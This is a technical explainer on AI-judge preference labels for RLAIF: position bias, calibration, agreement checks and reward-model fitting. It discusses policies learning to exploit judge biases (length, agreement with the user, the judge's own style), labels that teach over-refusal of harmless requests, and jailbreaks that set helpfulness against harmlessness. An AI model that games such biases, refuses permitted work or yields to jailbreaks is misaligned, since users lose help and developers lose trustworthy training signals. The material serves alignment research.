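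In the second pass, response A appears under the letter (B), so the program has to match the probabilities to the responses before averaging. It is easy to average the probabilities by letter instead, which gives an incorrect but plausible 0.66.

Bai and colleagues do not mention a second pass, but *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) includes one in its method. Three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model compared summaries in both orders. The largest chose the same position both times for 18 per cent of pairs, the middle one for 21 per cent and the smallest for 56 per cent. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the other two nearly always chose the one shown second. A correction for one judge's bias may therefore worsen another's, but averaging the two orders works for both.

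Some developers discard pairs when the two passes disagree. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge gives only a plain choice, a split counts as a tie, and neither response contributes to training. This wastes information when the judge provides probabilities, because even if the two passes pick different winners, the strength of each preference can show which response the judge favours overall. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter judge compare responses in both orders and allowed it to call them equal. Taking a verdict from each pass and then combining the verdicts gave a score of 56.7 per cent against human choices, with half credit for ties. Averaging the probabilities before taking a verdict raised the score to 73.1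 per cent.

Averaging removes only the effect of order. A judge that favours longer responses will favour them in both positions.

### When the judge reasons first

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. For this, Bai and colleagues used the helpful assistant as the judge, because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. They rephrased the principles as a user's request and began the judge's answer with "Let's think step-by-step". On a test of 438 comparisons with known answers, reasoning made the larger models clearly more accurate.

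Having the judge reason before its verdict also made the probabilities much less useful. The reasoning usually says which response is better, so the verdict only has to repeat it. If the judge writes that response A explains the legal risk and is therefore less harmful, the probability of A is then perhaps 0.98, even if the judge could just as easily have argued for B. The final token's probability no longer reflects the uncertainty about which argument the judge will write. If 61 of 100 separately sampled arguments favoured A, the average probability of A would still be about 0.6, although each individual probability would be close to 0 or 1.

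Wang and colleagues later measured this effect by calculating the spread of the judge's probabilities, on a scale where the two options are 0 and 1. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the average standard deviation on one benchmark was 0.065 when it answered directly and 0.002 when it reasoned first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to detect a judge's doubts from the probabilities of its final verdict. The attempt failed for the same reason, since the judge had already decided in its reasoning and only repeated that decision in the verdict.

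Averaging several samples of reasoning should restore some of the lost information, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five samples. Lee and colleagues found that agreement with human choices fell from 78.0 per cent with a single sample at temperature 0 to 72.8 per cent when they averaged sixteen at temperature 1. They suggest that sampling at higher temperatures produced worse reasoning. The two teams used different models and tasks, so a developer would have to test averaging on their own judge.

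### Soft, hard and clamped labels

The 2022 team took a simpler approach called clamping, which limits how confident a label can be. With a range of 0.40 to 0.60, any probability above 0.60 becomes 0.60 and any below 0.40 becomes 0.40. The alternatives are a soft label, which keeps the probability as it is, and a hard label, which records only the winner.

| Judge's probability for A | Hard | Soft | Clamped to 20–80% | Clamped to 40–60% |
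|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A hard label is the same whether the judge's preference is slight or nearly certain. The preference for response A over the one-sentence refusal gets the same label, 1, as the preference for A over the hacking app. When the judge answered without reasoning, Bai and colleagues found that soft labels gave "much better results than hard labels". They suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 70 per cent were right about 70 per cent of the time.

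With reasoning, clamping the judge's probabilities to between 20 and 80 per cent improved the results slightly, and a range of 40 to 60 per cent improved them further, so the team used the narrower range for its main results. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme responses. The gap between the preference model's two scores may explain this. To match a label of 0.98, the scores must differ by about 3.9, compared with 1.4 for a label of 0.80 and 0.4 for a label of 0.60. With smaller gaps, the policy gains less reward by pushing a response further in the direction the judge liked.

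Clamping turns nearly every label from a reasoning judge into either 0.40 or 0.60, which is in effect a hard label with a smaller gap. This reduces how much the preference model relies on any single verdict, but it does so equally for easy and difficult pairs, so it does not recover the judge's uncertainty.

The evidence for these choices is thin. Bai and colleagues list them among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to produce better and more varied responses, but give no measurements of the differences. The range of 40 to 60 per cent suited their judge and data, and there is no evidence that it suits others. Wang and colleagues offer some numerical support for keeping the probabilities. Across four judges and several ways of asking, using the full set of probabilities matched human choices better than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. But they measured only the accuracy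 of the judge's answers and did not train a policy on them.

### Google's experiments on prompting the judge

Lee and colleagues give more figures on the judge's prompt than Bai and colleagues did. They measured how often PaLM 2's preferred response matched the human choice, using three to four thousand comparisons for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, being helpful in conversation and being harmless. They used a short prompt, which was essentially a question about which response was better, and a detailed one that resembled the instructions human annotators get.

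| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, with reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

Most of the differences are small. Reasoning helped on all three tasks with the short prompt, but with the detailed one it did little for helpfulness and nothing for harmlessness. Detailed instructions helped mainly with summaries, perhaps because a good summary is harder to define. Worked examples improved only the harmlessness labels, and eight of them reduced agreement on summaries to 69.8 per cent. The examples in the 2022 prompt were there to show a pretrained model what kind of answer to give. Lee and colleagues used an instruction-tuned judge, which does not need examples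 for that.

The size of the judge mattered more than any of these details. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model's choices matched people's 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for the middle one and 62.7 per cent for the smallest. A larger judge costs more per label, but the cost ends once the dataset is complete.

A small improvement in the labels may visibly improve the final policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarising policies, one on labels from the short prompt and the other on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. The two sets of labels differed by less than two percentage points in how often they agreed with people. Human raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59 per cent of the time, or 55 per cent after a correction for length. This is a single pair of training runs, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

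They also estimated that, at GPT-4's 2023 prices, labelling one pair of summaries in both orders, with reasoning, cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human annotator. At those rates, 182,831 comparisons would cost about $11,000 from the model and $122,000 from people. The price gap has since widened. In *Lecture 7* of the RLHF course, Lambert puts AI feedback at less than one cent per prompt and human preference data at between $1 and more than $10.

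### How current judges differ

The 2022 method of reading two probabilities suits a model that answers immediately, but many current models reason first. Lambert describes a shift from comparing the probabilities of A and B to using a model that explains its reasoning and then chooses. Developers seldom train a special judge for this, because leading general models are already good at judging. Some models cannot skip the reasoning, and when *SLMJury* (2026) limited judges to ten tokens, these models used all ten before giving a verdict. They also need random sampling to work properly, so they cannot run at temperature zero.

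The judge's token probabilities may also be unavailable. Villuri and colleagues tested only open models because the leading commercial ones do not expose these probabilities. An interface that does provide them may list only the twenty most likely tokens, which may not include the losing option.

Reasoning is not always worth these complications. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, it usually helped small judges choose between two responses. With GPT-4o, it lowered agreement with people from 90.5 to 88.6 per cent on one benchmark and raised it from 85.9 to 87.3 per cent on another. A developer whose open model can answer directly can still use the older method, which gets a soft label from two short passes.

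With a judge that always reasons, the closest equivalent is to ask it several times, half in each order, and use the share of verdicts for A as the label. This share is noisy. If the judge's true preference for A is 0.61, eight verdicts will produce a majority for B about one time in six. The judge's verdicts on difficult pairs do vary this much. To train a reasoning judge, *RightDiff* (2026) used 5,000 comparisons that an earlier version of the judge had got right in two to six of eight attempts.

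The noise matters less than it seems, because the preference model learns from many pairs. Over a large number of similar pairs with one sampled verdict each, 61 per cent of the verdicts will favour A, so the average is right. Taking the majority of many verdicts for each pair and recording it as a hard label uses more computation and gives worse labels. They would favour A almost every time, and the preference model would learn to treat a slight preference as a certainty.

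## Checking the labels before training on them

Random mistakes in the labels mostly cancel out over a large dataset, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response do not. Suppose people prefer a refusal that explains itself to a curt one in 90 per cent of pairs, and the judge records the wrong winner at random 20 per cent of the time. (The numbers in this and later worked examples are illustrative.) The explained refusal then wins 74 per cent of the labels. The gap between the preference model's scores for the two refusals shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but the explained refusal still scores higher. The uncertainty in the 74 per cent figure falls from about nine percentage points with 100 pairs to about one with 10,000.

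If the judge favours longer responses, ten times as many labels would only give the preference model a more precise estimate of that bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual statistical approach, which treats each comparison as a noisy observation of an underlying reward and finds the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. A consistent bias in the choices becomes part of that reward, and the policy can later learn to exploit it.

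### Agreement with careful human labels

The most direct check is to draw a few hundred pairs from the dataset, have several people label each one under the principle the judge used, and count how often the judge chose the same response as the people did. With 400 pairs, a measured agreement rate of 80 per cent is accurate to within about four percentage points.

Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

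κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If the responses are in random order and ties are not allowed, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons labelled by human experts, the judges matched the experts on 79 to 85 per cent of pairs, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it, because with three equally common labels (A, B and tie), 85 per cent agreement would still give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties, while the kappas apparently include them, so disagreement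 about ties probably accounts for much of the gap.

A judge's results on one set of comparisons are also a poor guide to its results on another. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth. A developer therefore needs labels for pairs from the training data, however well a judge ranks on a public leaderboard.

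A judge's overall agreement with people can hide errors that go in one direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures agreement separately for pairs where people preferred one model's response and pairs where they preferred the other's. For harmlessness labels, it is useful to separate pairs where people preferred the more cautious response from pairs where they preferred the more forthcoming one. If the judge agrees with people on 95 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second, and the first group is three times as large, overall agreement is still 86 per cent, but the policy would learn to refuse too much.

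Agreement can vary just as widely between principles. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges rated replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria. Kappa becomes unreliable when nearly all the labels are the same. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), it was zero on some measures even though the judge and the human rater agreed on most responses, because one of them had given every response the same label.

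Bai and colleagues ran an early version of this check on the 438 comparisons mentioned above. Of these, 221 came from earlier work, but models could by then get well over 90 per cent of those right, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. These were mostly about subtle harms and included some where an evasive response should lose to a helpful and harmless one. The team compared language models, which answered the comparisons as multiple-choice questions, with preference models trained on human labels. The language models improved with size, and the trend suggested that those above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with the preference models. This was a good reason to try AI labels, but weaker evidence that the labels used in training were right, because the team had written the test itself and its questions were not a sample of the training pairs.

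### Tuning the judge's prompt on too few examples

When developers revise a judge's prompt because it disagrees with people, they need to test the new prompt on fresh examples. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that scored the quality of code from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 directories, its scores exactly matched the human scores 80 per cent of the time. With the same prompt, they matched 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54 directories.

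Those figures correspond to 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the judge still matched the original 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, but a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest, so part of the drop may come from that model's errors. Even without any tuning, 12 out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 per cent. Matching an exact score out of five is also harder than choosing between two responses, so the drop is more relevant to preference labels than the agreement rates themselves.

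Wahi then tried to improve the judge over six rounds on the full set. Tighter definitions, score caps for known defects and added verification steps produced no gain. Only making the judge write its rationale before its score helped, raising exact matches from 23 directories to 28. A developer should set aside some human-labelled pairs before revising the prompt, and test the judge on them only once, at the end.

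### Calibration

Soft labels also have to be well calibrated. To check this, a program groups the human-labelled pairs by the judge's probability for A, then compares each group's average probability with how often people chose A. The calibration error is the average difference across the groups.

Bai and colleagues plotted these two quantities for their test comparisons and found the judge's probabilities "reasonably well-calibrated". This is not true of every current judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the calibration error of a judge's token probabilities was 0.27 on 490 pairs. Most of the probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where they averaged 0.03 for response A, A won 31 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the judge to state a probability instead, the error fell to 0.12.

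Human labels can correct much of this overconfidence. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the gap between the judge's two scores by a constant fitted to human choices, then converts the result to a probability. With this correction, seven of eight judges had calibration errors between 0.027 and 0.058.

The same idea works for token probabilities. Suppose labels of 0.97 are right only 75 per cent of the time. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), are 3.48 for 0.97 and 1.10 for 0.75, so the constant is 1.10/3.48, or about 0.32. Multiplying log-odds by this constant would turn a label of 0.80 into 0.61. This preserves the difference between pairs the judge found easy and pairs it found hard, unlike clamping to a narrow range, but it cannot correct a judge that prefers the wrong response.

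### Consistency under small changes

Swapping the order of the responses shows how much position affects the judge. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for one position differed from a half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with built-in reasoning switched off where a model had it. Developers should also count how many verdicts change when the order is swapped, because a judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others can have an average bias of zero. The median judge changed its verdict on 9 per cent of MT-Bench pairs and 17 per cent of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

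Checking for position bias requires swapping the order of the two responses, because a biased judge can make the same mistake each time it is given the same prompt. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its test–retest reliability was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The judge should also give similar labels when the principle is reworded without changing its meaning. "Choose the less harmful response" and "Which response would do less harm?" should favour the same refusal of the wifi request. If they often disagree, the label depends on the phrasing. Larger changes to the question can change many labels. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), separate ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. Some of this disagreement may come from ties, where both responses received the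 same rating.

### A second judge

Agreement between two judges is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Two judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68 per cent of pairs, and the label they agree on is right 94 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, but their labels are still right only 80 per cent of the time.

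In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same explicit criteria to about 20,000 responses and agreed with a kappa of 0.94. Three people who labelled a sample agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The models may have agreed more because they applied the criteria more carefully, or because similar training led them to make similar mistakes.

Disagreement between judges is easier to use, because it identifies pairs for people to examine. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) shows why people have to settle it. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as a judge, and two older OpenAI models agreed with it poorly (kappas between 0.05 and 0.34). The researchers tended to blame the older models but admitted that this explanation was self-serving. Human labels partly supported it, but also showed that none of the judges matched human judgement well.

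### Favour towards length, agreement and the judge's own style

The remaining check is for qualities that the principle does not mention but the judge rewards. Length is the simplest to test. A developer can pad one response with sentences that add nothing and see whether its label improves. Recent evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used only one prompt format and warn against generalising. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports a length bias in three of four judges. Some correlation with length may be appropriate. If people preferred the longer responses in a dataset because they were more complete, a judge whose verdicts didn't vary with length would be undervaluing them.

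The developer can test whether the judge favours agreement with the user by adding the user's opinion to the request and keeping the responses fixed. For example, the user might say that getting into the neighbour's wifi is fine because the neighbour is never home. If the label then shifts towards a response that calls the plan reasonable, the judge is rewarding agreement.

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the effect, so the researchers attribute it to shared style or preferred kinds of evidence.

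In the 2022 procedure, both responses come from one policy, so this bias can't favour one model over another, but it can still favour the response that sounds more like the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes recording how probable each response is under the judge model to help explain the judge's preferences. A developer can do the same with the human-labelled pairs and look for cases where the judge chose the more probable response and people chose the other.

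### Labels with a recorded derivation

These checks show that some labels are wrong, but not where in the judge's decision the mistake occurred. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) proposes splitting the decision into steps that a program can store and replay. First, a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, fills in a form with six facts about the request, such as its topic and whether it asks for a specific method, and four about each response, such as whether it is mainly a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn these facts into a verdict on each response. The verdicts, from best to worst, are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict is labelled as preferred, and a tie produces no label.

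For the wifi request, the form would record a sensitive topic and a request for a method. The response that names a hacking app then counts as harmful compliance and ranks below either refusal. But the refusal that explains itself and the one-sentence refusal both count as justified refusals, so the system produces no label for that pair, even though Bai and colleagues wanted their assistant to learn the difference. A developer can still read the rules and see which fact or rule is missing.

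Lyu and Rahmani applied the method to 481 pairs and obtained 465 labels. A program reproduced every label from the stored facts and rules without calling the language model again. The facts were less reliable. On 200 requests that people had also labelled, the model failed to fill in the form eight times, writing a refusal or a message of support instead. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, so a dataset built this way would lose some of its most important cases. Among the completed forms with a clear human answer, the model wrongly recorded a request for step-by-step instructions 43 times and never missed a real one. This systematic error can lead the rules to label a harmless answer on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance.

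When the same language model judged the pairs directly, it reversed 93 of 443 labels. The researchers then trained a policy five times on each version of the labels. The policies trained on the rule-based labels refused 40.5 per cent of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, compared with 45.6 per cent for the policies trained on the judge's labels. Both groups refused about 85 per cent of toxic requests. The advantage of the rule-based labels is limited, because the rule-based method had selected the pairs, and the evaluation counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were safe or useful. The researchers also did not test whether people find more errors when they have the records.

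### Why a model's own judgements can improve it

When the judge and the policy are the same model, it is not obvious why the model would write responses that it can accurately label as harmful. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, suggests that pretraining gives a model more knowledge of human values than it uses when generating text, and that the constitution brings this knowledge out.

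Young represents each response as a vector *h*, a list of numbers standing for the model's internal state. Three directions in the same space matter:

- The safety direction *s* determines how safe a response really is. Its safety is *h*·*s* plus noise, where the noise covers whatever the model's internal state does not capture.
- The generation direction *w* determines what the model tends to write. A higher *h*·*w* makes a response more probable.
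- The constitution direction *c* determines the judge's choice. The larger (*h*₁ − *h*₂)·*c* is, the more probable it is that the judge prefers the first response.

The dot product of two vectors, written with a dot, is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. Training on the judge's preferences, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, changes the generation direction from *w* to *w* + λ*c*. A weaker penalty gives a larger λ. For a small change, Young proves that average safety rises if and only if

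(Σ*c*)·*s* > 0

where Σ describes how the vectors vary across the starting policy's responses. If they vary equally in every direction, the condition is simply *c*·*s* > 0. The constitution therefore has to point only partly towards safety. The abstract gives a stricter condition, that *c* must match true values better than *w* does, but the proof does not need it.

Young illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which the first dimension is safety and λ is 1. The last column gives the safety component after scaling the new direction to length 1.

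| Constitution | Direction *c* | Generation direction | Safety component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 |
| Well chosen | (0.95, 0.31) | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 |
| Harmful | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 |

Training with the harmful constitution makes the policy favour unsafe responses. Training with the well-chosen constitution also moves the policy by 0.31 in the second dimension. If that dimension were length, responses would become longer as well as safer, so meeting the condition does not rule out a systematic bias.

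A constitution can be harmful without looking harmful. Young suggests that principles favouring authenticity or "not being preachy" might work against safety. But the 2022 clauses against preachiness seemed to improve behaviour, so developers have to measure the effect of such wording in each case.

The judge is also limited by how much of true safety the model's internal state captures. Let ρ be the correlation between true safety and the captured part, and let σ be the standard deviation of safety. When choosing between two responses, even a judge with an ideal constitution falls short of one with perfect knowledge by an average of (1 − ρ)σ/√π. At ρ = 0.8, the judge gets 80 per cent of the possible gain. More comparisons cannot close the gap, but a model that represents values better can, so Young favours a larger judge over a larger dataset.

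Most of the result depends on assuming that safety, generation and judgement are all linear in the same vectors, and that a constitution activates a stable direction. Young does not explain how a text activates a direction, so the theory cannot be used to predict which constitutions will work. The claim that *w* points mostly away from values is a plausible guess based on how little pretraining text is about values. Young can relax linearity, but the argument fails for qualities such as formality, where both too much and too little are bad.

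Young ran no experiments. Google's finding that larger judges give better labels fits the theory, but it would also fit almost any explanation in which larger models make fewer mistakes. A more direct test is to compare how well a model judges with how well it writes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) had already proposed measuring the gap between the two. People could rate whether the response a model chooses from two of its own is better than one picked at random.

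### How much of the gain comes from a stronger judge

There is no puzzle if the judge is a stronger model than the policy, because its labels bring in outside knowledge. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this explains much of the improvement in open models. The usual recipe was to fine-tune a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then train it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step could raise the model's win rate by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning the same models on GPT-4's answers alone worked as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4.

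The comparison's setup favored AI feedback, since the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preferences and judged the final results. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the quality of the policy's own responses limited what it could learn from AI feedback. If all the responses are mediocre, preferences can teach the policy to choose the best of them, while a stronger model's answers give it better examples to learn from.

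Their result applies less clearly to the 2022 procedure, because they trained models to follow general instructions, without a constitution, and used direct preference optimisation. In the 2022 procedure, the judge and the policy came from the same series of models, but crowdworkers found the policy more harmless after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. A stronger judge is therefore not the only possible source of improvement.

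Two other papers from 2024 suggest that a weaker judge can help, though neither settles the dispute. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) tests preferences from a weak model that first learned from labelled data, so some of its knowledge comes from those labels. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters judged responses by what was "best for humanity". The judge first wrote its own answer, used it as a reference to criticise the other responses, and then chose between them. Policies trained on these preferences improved significantly on benchmarks.

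A developer with a strong judge can test whether a particular project needs the comparisons and the preference model. The developer has the judge write responses under the constitution, fine-tunes a second copy of the policy on them, and compares it with the policy trained using the preference model. If the second copy does as well, the comparisons and the preference model add work without improving the result.

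## Fitting the preference model and testing it before use

The judge compares two responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. To build a model that produces this score, engineers usually start from an existing language model, as Liu and colleagues describe. They replace its last layer, which assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, with one that outputs a single number. The rest of the model still converts the prompt and response into a vector of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, for example). The new layer multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts these weights and usually the rest of the model too.

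### From comparisons to scores

The comparisons contain no scores, so training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each response a positive strength and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the combined strength, so a response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. If a response's score is the natural logarithm of its strength, and *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B, then:

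P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by eᵃ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the gap *a* − *b*. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

The fit depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt can all shift by a different constant without making the fit worse. A response that scores 1.3 on the wifi request is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 0.4 on a request for a poem.

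Training then minimises a loss that measures how far the predicted probability *q* is from the label *p*:

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

This is the cross-entropy loss, and it works with soft labels unchanged. In the illustrative wifi comparison, the label is 0.61 for A (the refusal with an explanation) over B (the one-sentence refusal). Suppose that early in training the model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. The gap is −0.3, the predicted probability is 0.43 and the loss is about 0.74. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is *q* − *p*, here −0.18, so the update raises A's score relative to B's. The slope reaches zero when the prediction is 0.61, at a gap of ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45.

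The loss at that point is still 0.67 because the label is uncertain. A developer training on soft labels should compare the training loss with the lowest value the labels allow, which is well above zero.

With a hard label, widening the gap between two scores always lowers the loss, so only the other comparisons and the length of training limit the gap. With a label clamped at 60 per cent, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), about 0.41, and widening the gap further raises it. This limit applies to each pair separately. If responses like A are preferred to responses like B with a label of 0.60, and those are preferred to responses like C (the hacking app) with the same label, the model can still score A 0.81 above C, provided few pairs compare A and C directly.

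Developers have usually trained preference models on a single pass through the comparisons. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions in *RewardBench 2* and found that more than one pass can help.

### What the score averages over

The preference model's input doesn't include the principle used to judge each comparison, so nothing in it explains why labels from different principles conflict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". They prove that standard fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here is the average probability that a response beats the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model flexible enough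 to give any response any score.

The order of two responses can therefore depend on what else is in the dataset. Response D, from the earlier example, is a warm refusal that mentions in passing that many people never change their router's default password. Suppose the judge's labels, averaged over all the principles, are as follows.

| Response | Against B | Against D | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
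| B (one-sentence refusal) | – | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| D (warm refusal with a hint) | 0.55 | – | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C (hacking app) | 0.05 | 0.25 | – | 0.15 |

The judge slightly prefers D to B, but the fitted model scores B about 0.16 higher than D because B beats C more decisively than D does. Three scores cannot reproduce all three probabilities, so each prediction is off by nine percentage points, which reverses the order of B and D. With fewer comparisons against C, the model would rank D above B, as the judge does.

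Labels also record the judge's confidence, not how much the difference between the responses matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their choices. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though the few who need it lose far more than the others gain. In a constitution, a principle that applies to slight rudeness in most pairs can similarly outweigh one that applies to serious harm in a few. Soft labels do not fix this, because a judge can be certain that one response is slightly ruder.

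As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response. When they trained such a model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it gave uncertain scores where the two criteria conflicted. Many jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by making those criteria conflict. Marking down responses with uncertain scores made the preference model much less likely to prefer a jailbroken response.

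If every principle favours one response over another, an average across the principles should score the favoured response higher. A Borda count guarantees this, but *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the guarantee can fail when the model is less flexible than the Borda proof assumes. The paper treats each principle as a voter and each response as a point in space. Disagreement between voters penalises large score gaps, which roughly limits the total score difference the model can spread across pairs. Pairs that are common or far apart in the space use up most of that total, so the model can get a close pair wrong even though every voter agrees about it.

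Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen with scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Their proofs use specially arranged responses, so they don't show how often the failure occurs in real data or in a full-sized language model. For linear scores, they also prove that, under certain assumptions, unanimity holds when the vectors of differences between paired responses are equally long and spread evenly over all directions. This is a modest argument against building a dataset only from pairs with large, obvious differences.

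### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

The 2022 preference model had a second kind of hidden context, because Bai and colleagues gave it no input that separated the helpfulness comparisons from the harmlessness ones. The prompt was often enough to identify the criterion, since the harmlessness labels came with red-teaming prompts. The wifi request clearly belongs with those. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could belong with either set, and its score may combine a preference for full answers with a preference for caution in proportions nobody chose.

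AI labels made up 57 per cent of the comparisons, but that figure is a poor guide to their influence. When two responses have equal scores, a hard label pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.5, while a label clamped to 0.60 does so with a gradient of 0.1. If the crowdworkers' choices entered training as hard labels, as is usual, the total gradient from the helpfulness data would be nearly four times that from the clamped harmlessness data at the start. The trained policies do not show a corresponding shift towards helpfulness. The policy trained on clamped labels from a reasoning judge seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained on soft labels from a judge that answered directly. The judge's accuracy and the prompts also affect the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer has to measure it on held-out comparisons of each kind and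 adjust the mixture.

### A reward with readable weights

An alternative is to keep the considerations separate until the last step. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned Anthropic's current constitution into a rubric of separately scored criteria and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. Anyone can read the weights, and a developer can change one without collecting new labels.

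Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rubric from the constitution. Each item has a definition, a scale with a description of every level, the passage it comes from and notes for the grader. One item measures how far a clever argument moves a response towards crossing one of the constitution's absolute limits, from 0 (no wavering) to 2 (treating the argument as potentially decisive). The researchers then revised the items over several rounds so that each item covered a single behaviour, a higher score always meant more of that behaviour, and a grader could apply the item consistently. They split "political balance", for example, into one item for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and another for right-leaning ones. The final rubric has 329 items, about 60 per cent of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

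Some behaviours can't be identified from a single response. Praise for a poem, for example, might be flattery or an honest opinion. For sycophancy and discrimination, the grader therefore gets a new response to the same request with the user's opinion or the demographic details removed, and scores how much the substance changed.

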